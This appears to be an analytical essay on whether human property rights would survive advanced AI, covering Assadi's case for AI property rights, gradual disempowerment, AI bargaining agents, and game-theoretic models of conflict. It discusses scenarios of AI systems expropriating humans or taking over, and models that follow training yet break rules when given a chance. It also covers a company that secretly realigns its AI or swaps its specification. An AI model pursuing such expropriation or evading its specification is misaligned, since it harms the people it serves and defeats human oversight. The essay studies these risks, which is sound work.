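In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, makes an argument that doesn't depend on human labour having any value. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize everything in Alaska. Excluding federal property, it is worth roughly $1 trillion, or about $3,000 for every other American. Seizing it is illegal, but 49 states are enough to amend the constitution, and Alaska would lose a civil war. Other Americans do care about Alaskans, but Assadi thinks the main reason they don't seize the property is that everybody else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He cites Soviet Russia's War Communism as an example of the economic collapse that can follow.

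He thinks AI systems would reason in the same way about robbing humans. The argument has five premises:

1. There are many AI systems, and none of them can overpower all the others.
2. They own property, under the same law that protects human property.
3. If some of them rob humans, the rest become less sure of keeping their own property, or of finding others willing to work and trade.
4. What they expect to lose in this way is more than they would gain by taking what humans own.
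5. They can't agree on a new rule, with humans left out, that they would trust as much as the old one.

If all five conditions hold, AI systems do better by leaving human property alone. The argument is just as strong if humans live entirely on rents and dividends.

It doesn't require AI systems to value property for its own sake either, and Assadi doubts that humans do. Hunter-gatherers often make a successful hunter share his kill. They ridicule and ostracise someone who refuses, and may eventually murder him. Large societies protect unequal holdings because this solves a coordination problem, and AI systems would have that problem too. But Assadi's example could also worry property owners, because the rule that hunter-gatherers coordinate on takes meat away from the man who caught it.

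A hypothetical example shows what the fourth premise requires. Suppose humans hold 10 percent of all wealth and AI systems hold the other 90. If the AI systems take the human share, their wealth rises from 90 units to 100, a gain of about 11 percent. If doing so also gives them a 10 percent chance of losing everything, they lose 10 units on average, which cancels the gain. The table repeats the calculation for other shares. It assumes that taking the wealth costs nothing apart from this risk and that AI systems care only about their average wealth.

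| Humans' share of all wealth | Gain to AI systems from taking it | Added risk of losing everything that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 10% | 11% | 10% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Once humans hold only a thousandth of all wealth, a tiny risk is enough to deter AI systems from seizing it. So precedent protects human owners best when their share has become very small, and it protects only what they have left. Early in the transition, when people own nearly everything, AI systems have much more to gain from seizing it, so people have to rely on those systems being too weak to do so or still needing human help.

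As the human share of wealth shrinks, AI systems have less to gain from seizing it, but the deterrent may weaken too. If people own 0.1 percent of the world's wealth and live in a few places that nobody else wants, the other AI systems may not be alarmed when somebody robs them. The table also treats AI systems as a single group. A lone system with 1 percent of all wealth would become 10 percent richer by seizing the humans' 0.1 percent, while every owner would share the damage to confidence in property. The other systems would have to punish it, so the argument from precedent, too, depends on a majority that enforces property rights.

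The second premise is a proposal rather than a forecast, because AI systems own nothing today. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an episode of Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Assadi says he would give property rights to AI systems whose goals persist across situations. He doesn't think present systems have such goals. Systems with these rights could refuse work, demand wages and hold land or shares. People could own anything except the AI systems themselves, just as nobody may own slaves any more. Protecting human property in this way would therefore first require ending developers' ownership of their own models, which is a large class of human property.

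Filan asks why anyone would then build an AI system. Assadi answers that a company could train its system to want to hand over its wages, or that the law could give the company a stake in what the system earns. Filan finds the first answer suspicious, because a company that can train a system to give away its wages can presumably train it not to rob people. Assadi agrees that property rights would have little point if such training worked forever. He expects it to work on early systems but thinks values will drift as later systems replace them. He wants the property system in place before that happens.

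### Drawing the line somewhere else

Maynard Smith and Parker found that a rule about possession can be stable, and so can the opposite rule. Likewise, AI systems that need a rule about property don't necessarily need one that includes humans. Assadi considers three alternatives: property for one supreme AI system, property for those with superhuman skill at coordination, and property for AI systems only.

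He acknowledges that his argument fails if one system becomes stronger than everyone else combined, because that system would have nobody to coordinate with and no reason to fear a precedent. How likely this is depends on takeoff speed, meaning how fast AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability. Takeoff could be fast if a feedback loop develops in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software speeds up the next round of research.

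Assadi relies here on a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth. Its key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates into an explosion if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is perhaps an even chance that *r* for AI has recently been above 1, but calls the estimates extremely noisy. He also argues that past progress depended on growing supplies of chips and data, which couldn't keep up during an explosion. He guesses that there is a 5 to 10 percent chance of an explosion.

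Without an explosion, he expects AI systems to overtake people at different tasks at different times. A system may excel at competitive programming and still be unable to replace a junior developer. AI systems and people would therefore work together under one set of laws for a long period, and the systems would be "stuck with" those laws once human labour was obsolete.

Even slow progress could leave very few independent parties. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that millions of copies of one AI system may act as a single decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. They also think the first system with general human-level ability could crowd out investment in others. If the copies did act as one, giving each its own bank account would not protect people.

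The second alternative would protect only AI systems that are extraordinarily good at acting together. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate perfectly. Even fully rational parties can fail to reach a bargain because they hide information from each other or can't bind themselves to keep a promise. AI systems might show each other their source code, but neural networks are hard to understand, even for the systems themselves. They might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party could hide a back door in it.

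Perhaps AI systems would need only to be much better at it than we are. People, after all, don't make contracts with ants. Assadi cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's reply that ants could do useful jobs, such as cleaning the inside of pipes, if we could explain the jobs to them. AI systems, by contrast, can talk to people. Assadi adds that Amazon doesn't take the cart of a man who sells ice cream on a beach, even though the man doesn't understand Amazon's software or corporate structure.

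The ice-cream seller is a weaker example than it looks because Amazon doesn't command the police, and if it took his cart, he could go to a court that has power over Amazon. His case shows that an unsophisticated owner can be safe when someone other than the more powerful party enforces the law, but the worry is that AI systems will enforce it themselves.

The most troubling alternative is property rights for AI systems only. The systems could honour each other's claims and ignore ours without making property any less useful among themselves. I find thezvi's doubt that present property rights will survive most persuasive in this case. There is also an uncomfortable precedent in slave-owning societies, which for centuries protected property among free people while enslaved people could own little or nothing. Free people didn't generally conclude that their own property rights were at risk.

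Robbing a group is safer for the majority when a clear difference separates that group from everyone else. Robbing everyone whose name begins with M would worry people whose names begin with N, because they could easily be next. But if AI systems robbed humans, the only group not made of software, the remaining owners could regard it as a special case that wouldn't extend to them.

On AXRP, Filan doubts that Alaska is a good comparison, because other Americans are in much the same position as Alaskans, while AI systems that produce everything would be in a different position from humans who produce nothing. He argues that the AI systems could exclude those who do no useful work without excluding anyone who contributes.

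Assadi replies that AI systems will become idle too. He imagines weak, medium and strong systems. The weak ones still do useful work when the others propose to rob humans, but newer models will eventually make them obsolete, leaving them with savings and no job. If they have helped to establish that the useless may be robbed, the same rule will then apply to them. He compares this to supporting a rule that those who don't work shall not eat when you are hoping to retire.

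This is a good reply as long as AI systems keep improving and the older ones can't be upgraded. Filan points out that progress might eventually stop, and that engineers could design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, unlike human brains. Assadi answers that economies change even when technology doesn't, for example through new fashions and new ways of organising companies, so no system could be sure of staying useful. He also thinks people might be able to upgrade themselves.

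They then discuss the strongest systems, which might never have to fear obsolescence. Suppose these do 60 percent of all work, weaker systems do 40 percent and humans do none. Assadi thinks that if the strongest systems robbed humans, the weaker ones would strike or demand higher wages, and that this could cost the strongest more than human property is worth. Filan replies that the strongest could seize the weaker systems' computers and run more copies of themselves, a temptation that no human conqueror has had. Assadi answers that the weaker systems could wreck the computers first. Neither knows whether computers will be easy to wreck in such a world.

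Filan also asks why people eat pigs if precedent is so powerful. By Assadi's reasoning, they should stop, for fear of teaching AI systems how to treat weaker creatures. Assadi replies that pigs are outside any bargain because they don't respect anyone else's life or property. Assadi adds that most people have never thought about AI systems judging them, whereas AI systems will know that stronger successors are coming. Filan observes that people who work on the risks of AI have thought about it a great deal, and most of them aren't vegetarians. This evidence is small and informal, but it counts against Assadi because these people are the most likely to have followed the argument.

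Assadi makes a better case when he discusses what might make a sharp line between AI systems and people less natural. He notes that most possible ways of dividing the world don't lead to war, and asks why AI systems should unite with each other when they could join mixed groups of machines and people. He thinks the most likely cause of their uniting would be our denying them all rights. Slaves who revolted against Rome crucified captured citizens, and Haiti's first emperor ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. If AI systems had property, their interests would differ from one another's, as an owner's do from a tenant's, and some of those interests would match those of particular people. Hanson hoped common institutions would have the same effect.

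Assadi doesn't claim that this would make people safe. On AXRP he puts the risk of human extinction or something similar at 5 to 10 percent if his advice is followed, mainly because one system or a tightly coordinated group might surpass everyone else very quickly. He thinks the risk might be twice as high otherwise. The chance that people lose much of their property must be higher than these guesses about catastrophe, since people could survive and still lose it.

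### What conquerors took

Both sides of this argument appeal to history. People who worry about AI, such as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, point to technologically advanced societies that took land from weaker ones. Assadi answers that conquerors seldom took everything. He says he is not an expert on some of this history, so the details need some caution, but the differences between the cases are instructive.

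In Mexico, he says, the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobility, and the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its lands. In India, some royal houses that predated British rule kept their lands throughout it. The rulers of Hyderabad lost theirs only in 1948, after the British had left. He also tells a story about the Mongols, who planned to kill the population of northern China and turn the country into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it.

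Royal families are a poor sample, because they may keep their property while their subjects lose theirs. When Filan objects that conquerors often enslaved people, Assadi answers only that this wasn't typical. The conquerors in all three stories also had a use for the people they had conquered. On AXRP, Assadi explains that the Spanish kept the Aztec royals because it made the country easier to run, and that the Mongols spared Chinese farmers because farmers pay taxes. This is evidence for the argument from trade, but it tells us little about how conquerors act when they need nothing from the inhabitants.

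The settlers in Tasmania wanted land and did not need the inhabitants. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had gradually lost many technologies. Assadi says that when Europeans arrived around 1800, they found no government to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in scattered fighting and removed the survivors to a penal settlement, where most of them died. A population descended from Tasmanian women and European seal hunters survives. Assadi accepts this as the clearest case of total expropriation that served the conquerors' interests. He thinks AI could be different because the gap in ability would open gradually, and people and AI systems would already share a system of property by the time the gap was large.

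The Cherokee lost their land despite adopting American institutions. Under a policy associated with Thomas Jefferson, the American government pressed Native American nations to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest. The Cherokee did so, set up a government similar to the American one, and signed treaties with the United States. White settlers invaded their land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson's administration abandoned the treaties and sent the Cherokee to Oklahoma.

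Assadi argues that this was irrational even for selfish reasons, because nations further west learned not to trust American offers, and the wars that followed were longer and costlier. He may be right that it hurt the United States as a whole. But the settlers got the land, while the wars mostly harmed soldiers, taxpayers and later settlers, so the prospect of war didn't deter anybody. To do better, AI systems would have to stop one another from seizing human land, as the American government failed to do with its settlers.

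Filan raises a related worry on AXRP. Even if robbing humans is a bad idea for every AI system, each might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying it. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one tries is about 63 percent. Once one has succeeded, the others have less reason to hold back. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning but hopes that AI systems would police one another. Filan remarks that it would have been hard for the United States to police Andrew Jackson.

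Even Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though not necessarily just, would have left the Cherokee with perhaps a tenth of their land. Assadi describes the plan as a partly forced sale in exchange for ploughs and training. The Cherokee might have eaten as well as before, so the plan could have preserved a minimum standard of living, but it would not have preserved their title to the rest of the land.

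## How owners could keep their titles and lose control

Owners could lose most of the benefit of their property even if AI systems never steal anything and the courts keep working. For example, the owner of a steel factory might lose all her customers to a better material, or sign a contract that gives away the factory's profits. She would still be the registered owner, and nobody would have broken a law.

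### New kinds of capital

England's landowners entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Beren Millidge uses their decline to argue that owning capital won't keep humans in charge of a fast-growing economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites this point in its argument that people could lose influence without a sudden takeover.

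The landowners' fields still produced wheat, but most economic growth came from mills, ironworks and railways. In principle, a landowner could have sold his fields and bought a share in every new business, but investors can buy only what somebody offers to sell, and the founder of a very profitable business may not need their money. He can build one mill, use its profits to build a second, and own both. If he rents the site, he can pay the ordinary rent and keep the rest of the mill's earnings, because he knows far better than the landlord what those earnings will be.

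The most valuable capital during the transition could be computing power, trained models or something nobody has thought of yet. Even if existing owners capture most of the new wealth, the small portion that goes to newcomers adds up over time. Suppose that each time the economy grows tenfold, existing owners receive a fraction *c* of the new wealth and newcomers receive the rest. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the original owners' share of total wealth by 0.1 + 0.9*c*, because newcomers from one increase count as existing owners in the next.

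| Part of new wealth going to existing owners | Original owners' share after thousandfold growth | After millionfold growth | Their wealth after thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 973 times the original |
| 90% | 75% | 57% | 754 times |
| 50% | 17% | 3% | 166 times |

The original owners keep legal title to their property and live far above a minimum standard of living, but they lose their share of total wealth. Similarly, many descendants of the aristocracy probably live better than their ancestors did because they have modern medicine.

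Astral Codex Ten describes an opposing argument that if everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone should earn the same return and keep roughly the same share of total wealth. This works only if everyone can buy the same assets, and the best firms may turn some investors away. However, AI developers have had to sell large stakes to pay for their computers, so outside investors have had a better chance to buy in than landowners had with mills that funded their growth from profits.

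Small owners could pool their money. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) suggests that if only large investors can buy into private firms, a state fund might be an efficient way to manage citizens' wealth. The fund's managers, rather than the citizens, would vote the shares.

If the newcomers in this calculation are all human, some people lose their share to others, but humanity as a whole loses nothing. That changes if AI systems can own property, or if people sign their property over to whoever controls those systems.

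### Bad bargains

In the LessWrong post *On owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen argues that an AI system could respect property rights on paper and still find a legally binding way to make people sign everything away. He thinks humans would be far too stupid to trade with it on anything like equal terms.

In contract cases, courts generally assume that adults can judge their own interests. They will cancel a contract for reasons such as fraud or threats, but rarely just because the price was bad. An owner who makes a foolish sale is therefore usually bound by it, even though the law protects her against theft.

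Anthropic's *Project Deal* is an early experiment with a market in which AI systems bargain for people. In December 2025, the company ran a classified-ads marketplace for a week among 69 employees in its San Francisco office, each with a budget of $100. Its Claude models interviewed the volunteers about what they wanted to trade, then handled all the negotiations. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, stronger models got better prices, and people with weaker models did not know they were losing out.

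This was a small experiment among colleagues, with little at stake, and it compared AI models with each other rather than an unaided person with a model. But the losers didn't notice, which is worrying because someone who doesn't know she is getting bad deals has no reason to look for a better agent. Small losses also add up, since an AI agent could make a hundred deals in a morning, and an owner who lost 1 percent of her wealth in each would have about 37 percent left.

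Kulveit and colleagues propose developing AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and stay competitive. A delegate could stop the crudest swindles. The Anthropic experiment suggests that it would also have to be about as capable as the other side's agent, and poorer owners may not be able to afford one that is.

Guardianship is another possible safeguard. Many legal systems let a child cancel most contracts, and let a court appoint someone to manage the affairs of an adult who can't manage them alone. A legislature could extend this protection to anyone who deals with a much more capable party, for example by requiring an independent guardian to approve large sales. The owner would keep her title and be less likely to lose her wealth, but she could no longer do as she likes with her property. And if only an AI system is capable enough to be the guardian, her wealth would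 depend on that system acting in her interest.

A simpler approach is to make some holdings impossible to sell. The LessWrong post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* proposes this for claims on resources in space. Everyone would receive an allocation that they couldn't sell, use as collateral or lease for a thousand years. American law already has similar rules. People generally can't sign away their Social Security benefits or most pension rights, and some trusts prevent the beneficiary from giving up future payments. The post contrasts its proposal with post-Soviet Russia, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade.

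The drawback is that people can't make trades that would benefit both sides. Someone who wants medical treatment now and has no interest in owning a distant star couldn't trade the star for the treatment. The post's answer is that the law already forbids people to sell themselves into slavery, even willingly. Trammell and Ho mention milder restrictions, such as limits on borrowing against a future basic income or on selling shares that the government hands out. They see a case for such rules if people would otherwise save too little or invest badly, perhaps because they are used to always being able to go back to work.

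A ban on selling could also make the landowners' problem worse. Someone who isn't allowed to sell her farmland can't move her money into factories, so she keeps title to land that is worth a shrinking share of the economy. To avoid this, the restriction would have to apply to the value of the holding rather than to the land itself, and somebody would have to be allowed to reinvest that value, which again requires a trustworthy guardian.

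### AI systems that save more than people do

thezvi argues that if AI systems may own capital, they will eventually own nearly all of it, even if everybody respects human property. The best returns will go to systems that pursue returns, directly or on instruction. People also spend part of their income on living, and some human owners save more than others, but an AI system could reinvest almost everything.

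Suppose people start with 99 units of wealth and AI systems with 1. The AI systems' wealth doubles every year, while people's wealth grows by 50 percent a year because they invest less well and spend more. After 16 years, each group has about half of all wealth. After 32 years, people are more than 400,000 times as rich as at the start and nobody has taken anything from them, but they have only about 1 percent of all wealth.

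In this example people lose their share but seem to keep their floor. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which humans remain rich in absolute terms but have less and less influence over the economy. Most economic activity might eventually serve AI operations, for example by building vast computing facilities, even as the usual statistics showed a boom.

People could become much richer and still find necessities hard to afford, because AI systems would compete with them for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of land rises as fast as total wealth, then after 32 years people's fortune, though 400,000 times larger, buys only about a hundredth of the land it bought at the start. Food could become too expensive for many people even while entertainment was almost free. Kulveit and colleagues call it absolute disempowerment when humans struggle to meet even basic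 needs in a rich economy. They also suggest that markets might stop maintaining supply chains that only humans use, since human customers would account for so little of total spending.

This depends on which goods become scarce. A person whose wealth has grown 400,000-fold can easily afford bread if land and energy become only a thousand times more expensive. How fast AI systems find new supplies, perhaps in space, therefore matters as much as how much they save.

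AI systems own nothing today, and the obvious safeguard is to keep it that way. Kulveit and colleagues list restrictions on AI ownership and market participation as possible measures, along with progressive taxes on the revenue AI generates. They acknowledge that restrictions would sacrifice some of the value AI systems could create, and that the greater this loss, the more a company would gain by evading the rules. If only some countries adopt restrictions, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least control. For these reasons, they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

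A ban would be hard to define, too. A company owned by human shareholders could let an AI system make all its financial decisions. The law would count this as human ownership, though the shareholders might understand nothing about what their company was doing. Enforcing the ban strictly would make it difficult for AI systems to trade at all, as thezvi points out. It would also remove the stake in the legal order that Assadi and Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to have.

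### A state that no longer needs its citizens

Jennifer's title is worth something because the police will come when she calls. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments serve their citizens partly because of elections, but even more because governments depend on their citizens. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers and police officers to carry out orders they might refuse, and officials to apply the law with some human judgement. Even a dictator needs people to staff his security forces, and has to worry about a revolt.

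AI could weaken each of these constraints. If AI systems produce most output, most tax revenue comes from the profits from AI, and the government has less reason to invest in its people. If AI systems also do the policing, there may be nobody in the chain of command who would refuse an order, and better surveillance could let the government stop protests before they begin. If they draft and interpret the laws, citizens may be unable to follow the rules without another AI system to explain them. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, because governments would adopt the systems to save money and keep up with other countries.

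Workers who object to a government's policies can strike, but machines keep working when their shareholders object. Property owners may still think they are in a stronger position than workers, since a government that taxes AI profits is taxing them. They can threaten to move their capital abroad, but this is easier with money than with a data centre.

An owner would keep her title in the register, but the state could change the rights that came with it. The state could raise the tax on her shares, add fees, or make lawsuits too complicated for her to win. She would probably lose her share of the wealth first, and any guaranteed minimum would last only as long as the state chose to maintain it.

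Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens' work, offer some evidence. Kulveit and colleagues say these states can act more independently of their people and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, goes further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Their citizens have little political power but mostly live well above a basic standard of living, so these two cases support the worry about losing control much better than the worry about poverty.

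Trammell and Ho think the pessimistic view may be too fatalistic. Almost every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled. These arrangements can sustain themselves, because a rich person who cheats on his taxes faces a legal system that everyone else pays for. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) also argues that the standard case for markets and democracy largely holds even with transformative AI, and that democratic institutions could still commit to peaceful redistribution.

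Today's transfers are encouraging, but they are not a close precedent for a fully automated economy. Working people support the elderly partly because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the state still needs workers for labour and as soldiers. Under full automation, hardly any voter would have that leverage. There has not yet been a democracy in which the whole electorate depends on transfers or dividends.

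Redistribution through the state could increase the dependence. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people lose the bargaining power they had as taxpayers and the government gains power over them as the source of their income. *Position* recommends that governments pass its tax before they lose the incentive to do so. Acting early helps get the law passed, but a government that later lost the incentive could still repeal it.

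Trammell and Ho therefore compare policies by how much control they give citizens over capital. A basic income gives very little. Shares that citizens own directly give more, because the owners can vote and collect dividends even if the company moves abroad. The most extreme option they consider is to give each citizen some valuable equipment with a "kill switch" that lets the owner redirect, shut down or destroy it. Citizens could then switch off capital as workers now withdraw their labour in a strike. They admit that this may sound cartoonish and that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would be immensely dangerous. The switches would also have to keep working even if a government wanted to disable them.

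Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also stress that disempowerment could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions exactly.

### Who decides what the AI systems enforce

If AI systems do the policing and manage the companies, the survival of property rights depends heavily on the instructions developers give those systems. Developers write these instructions down in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public specification of how its models should behave, and train the models to follow them.

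In a reply to Lermen in the comments on *On owning galaxies*, Scott Alexander explains why such documents might preserve property. He agrees that nobody gets anything if AI systems turn out to have the wrong goals. If developers can control the systems, he thinks they may well follow a specification in the spirit the company intended. He expects the specification to say roughly what an employer would tell a good remote worker: serve the users, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company, and defer to some board that can change the rules. He doesn't expect much time to change this approach between AI that can do a remote worker's job and superintelligence.

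The present legal order would then continue by default. Policymakers would ask the AI systems how to get through the transition safely, and the systems would give excellent advice within existing law. The people in charge would mostly be rich and not want to overturn the social order, and nobody would have time to organise a revolution. Alexander offers this only as one possibility. In Astral Codex Ten, he calls futures in which a few oligarchs capture everything a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance.

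Lermen's main objection is that whoever controls the AI holds the power. He asks whether a chief executive who had aligned a superintelligence to himself would step down because the board pointed out its legal right to remove him. Shareholders are even further than the board from controlling the AI, since they neither write the specification nor train the model.

Alexander replies that one executive would find it very hard to take over alone. The executive would have to replace the alignment researchers with loyal and extremely competent people and have them retrain every important model, probably over several months, without anyone telling the government. His company would also need a lead so large that all other companies and countries together couldn't stop him. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get the staff to poison the 1 percent of patients he dislikes.

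This is a good answer to the fear of a lone usurper, but other commenters raise harder cases. One points out that the whole company could align the AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense, and nobody inside would have a reason to expose the plan. Another describes a takeover in small steps, each harmless on its own. For example, the company could define the specification as the latest signed version on its website, and somebody who had kept a copy of the signing key could replace the specification at the last moment.

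One commenter thinks a small group in control might share the gains according to stock ownership, because board members are legally accountable to shareholders and shares would be a natural focal point for dividing things up. He puts the chance of this at roughly 1 to 2 percent. Another answers that the natural focal point for conspirators is an equal split among themselves, since their shareholdings would probably differ widely from one another and a split by shares would give most of the universe to people outside the group. Shares have the advantage that ownership is already recorded. But the experiments with discs suggest that an existing assignment is a much weaker focal point when it is very unequal, and the conspirators could talk to each other rather than rely on a focal point.

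Alexander's favourite example is ambiguous in the same way. He refers Lermen to the milder ending of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, in which an Oversight Committee of business and government leaders controls the AI systems. One reader saw the committee as a new ruling class that had replaced the shareholders, as barbarian lords replaced Roman patricians. Alexander answers that a takeover needs the cooperation of part of the existing system, whose members might keep money for the same reasons they keep it now. Property would then survive only as long as the committee found it useful.

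Lermen also doubts that a specification written for chatbots would bind a superintelligence. Training mostly rewards a model for answering or refusing requests in the right way, and a system could learn to do that and still break the rules if it had a real chance to take over. He also notes that under OpenAI's document, models should not act as enforcers of law or morality, which he thinks contradicts the hope that they will uphold property rights. The contradiction is smaller than he suggests, since a system can obey property law without policing anyone else, but Jennifer would still need somebody to evict the people in her factory.

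Owners could also lose their wealth because an AI system is benevolent. Lermen argues that a system that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to keep the arbitrary distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. Alexander accepts that such a system might redistribute everything, but he thinks it would be very hard to build and that companies have no reason to try.

A benevolent system might have some reason to respect existing holdings, because people have made plans around them and would be distressed to lose their homes. That argument supports letting people keep their homes and giving everyone a generous minimum, but it is much weaker support for someone who expects her shares to entitle her to a galaxy. In the example with the three owners, a system that cared equally about all of them would probably not give 70,000 of the 100,000 units to the first.

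## Whether fixed claims reduce conflict among people

Even if AI systems do exactly what their owners tell them, people may still fight over who owns the results. Some people who work on AI alignment hope that a firm promise to respect existing holdings would give everyone less reason to fight.

The argument for fixed claims is that people who fear losing everything do dangerous things. A state that falls behind in AI may expect a rival to dominate it permanently. A firm may expect its products to become worthless, and workers may expect to lose their wages with nothing to replace them. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) warns that developers may neglect safety research in order to finish first. Rich families may hoard land, and a government may bomb a rival's data centres while it still can. If everyone could be sure of keeping what they have, coming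 second would be tolerable and people could be more careful.

How well fixed claims reduce conflict depends on how much of the prize they cover. Suppose two AI firms compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 50. If one rushes while the other is careful, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, and otherwise the firm that rushes wins 80 percent of the time. Rushing is worth 0.9 × 80, or 72, so the firm rushes. Now suppose each firm is guaranteed 45 unless there is a disaster, and they compete only for the remaining 10. Rushing is then worth 0.9 × (45 + 8), or 47.7, which is less than the 50 a firm can expect if both are careful.

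The promise succeeds here because it covers 90 percent of the prize. If it covered only the firms' original 50 units each, and total wealth grew to 100,000 units, they would still be competing for 99,900. Rushing would be worth about 72,000 units to each firm, and being careful would be worth 50,000. A guaranteed floor therefore does little to slow a race between parties who want as much as they can get, though it may reassure people who mainly want to avoid ruin. To remove the incentive to race, the promise would also have to cover shares of the new wealth.

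In the most hopeful version, property rights would be secure, everyone would live well, and AI systems would compete on their owners' behalf. People could then take decades to work out what they want and settle their disagreements without losing wealth or influence in the meantime. Unfortunately, fixed claims would also protect people who reason badly. Today, a community with absurd beliefs tends to lose money and influence to its neighbours. With fixed claims, it could keep its share of the universe and spend it on something its own members would reject if they thought more clearly.

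Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn propose a related criterion for AI policy, which they call continuity. They want enough order for people to make deals while nobody knows who will come out ahead, and they want to "prevent concentration and permutation from being unnecessarily large". Concentration means that wealth or power becomes more unequal, as it would if the owner of 70 units ended up with everything. Permutation means that people's future wealth has less to do with their present wealth, as it would if she swapped places with the owner of 5.

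Continuity is a weaker demand than preserving holdings, and sometimes a different one. When the first owner's 70 units grew to 99,970 and the others' holdings stayed the same, everyone kept their titles, but wealth became far more concentrated. Bostrom and colleagues also recommend continuity only to people who dislike such shifts, either for moral reasons or because they expect to lose from them. The owner of 5 units may not be among them, since she could expect about 33 units if the three owners drew lots for their original holdings.

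### What uncompensated taking costs

Governments already take land for roads and railways. Frank Michelman called the losses that result when they don't pay for it "demoralization costs", and his analysis became highly influential among constitutional scholars, according to Harvard's *legal theory*. These losses include the distress of the owners and those who sympathise with them. They also include lost production, because these people, and anyone who fears the same treatment, may work less, invest less or cause unrest.

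Compensation has costs too, since somebody has to value the property and settle the claims. Suppose a project gives society a net gain of 50. Refusing to compensate would cause demoralization costs of 30, while settling the claims would cost 10. The government should compensate, which leaves a gain of 40. If settling the claims would cost 45, the government should go ahead without paying, which leaves a gain of 20. If the project's gain were only 8, the government should drop it, because either choice would cost more than 8.

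An owner who loses her house to the state is as badly off as one who loses it to an earthquake. The usual explanation for why the seizure would be more demoralizing is that a majority chooses whose property to take and can do so again, which gives everyone else a reason to spend time and money protecting themselves. Assadi expects AI systems that see humans robbed to protect themselves in the same way.

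Full automation would weaken this argument. Discouragement can't reduce the output of an owner who no longer works or manages anything. If AI systems also do the saving and investing, the remaining harms from taking her property are her distress and any trouble she can cause. Demoralization costs would matter most early in the transition, when the people funding power stations and chip factories still need to believe they will keep the returns.

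Several legal scholars also objected to compensation in the 1980s, according to Harvard, arguing that owners who are sure of it will overinvest in property the public may later need. *Uncompensated Takings* describes prominent scholars who would end the duty to compensate and let owners buy private insurance instead. Insurance is a poor substitute in this case, because the transition could cause losses for every policyholder at once and bankrupt the insurer. But the worry about overinvestment also applies to a promise to honour whatever people own when AI takes over.

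### When a split of 60 and 40 stops working

A promise to respect holdings also has to survive changes in power. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight. Because war harms both sides, they would always prefer some peaceful division to fighting, so a good explanation of war has to identify what stops them from agreeing to one. One possibility is a commitment problem, like the one Salib and Goldstein described between humans and AI systems. Powell (2006) develops this explanation in *War as a Commitment Problem*.

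Suppose two countries hold 60 and 40 of 100 units of wealth. A war would destroy 20 units, and the winner would take the remaining 80. If the richer country would win 60 percent of the time, war is worth 48 units to it on average and 32 to the poorer country. Both therefore prefer peace under any split that gives the richer country between 48 and 68 units. The existing split gives it 60, so both do better by keeping that split.

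Now suppose AI improves the richer country's chance of winning. The table shows how the range moves.

| Richer country's chance of winning | Its share in splits that both prefer to war | Does the 60/40 split hold? | Most the poorer country can expect from peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48 to 68 | Yes | 52 |
| 75% | 60 to 80 | Only just | 40 |
| 80% | 64 to 84 | No | 36 |
| 85% | 68 to 88 | No | 32 |
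| 90% | 72 to 92 | No | 28 |

If the chance rises to 80 percent, the old split no longer works, but the countries can still avoid war. The poorer country has to give something up, but it may still get as much as 36, more than the 32 it could expect from fighting before the change. If it foresees a rise to 90 percent, it can hope for at most 28 by waiting, so it does better to fight now, even though it will probably lose.

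The richer country would like to prevent this war, since it gets 60 from peace at the old split and only 48 from war. It could promise never to ask for more than 60. But once it has a 90 percent chance of winning, it can expect 72 from fighting, and its promise gives it no reason to settle for less. Fearon adds that the weaker side in this position attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and may do so without fearing an invasion.

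Powell shows that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far between one round and the next that the shift is worth more than fighting would waste. Here a rise of 30 percentage points is worth 24 of the 80 units that survive a war, more than the 20 that the war wastes. If the same rise took ten years, the countries would have a much better chance of adjusting the split step by step. So a rapid takeoff in AI would be dangerous even between countries that understood each other perfectly. Keeping the peace during a slow takeoff might require countries to revise their claims repeatedly instead of fixing them.

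More destructive weapons make the old split safer. If the war destroyed 40 units instead of 20, the richer country could expect only 54 from fighting, even with a 90 percent chance of winning, so it would rather keep its 60.

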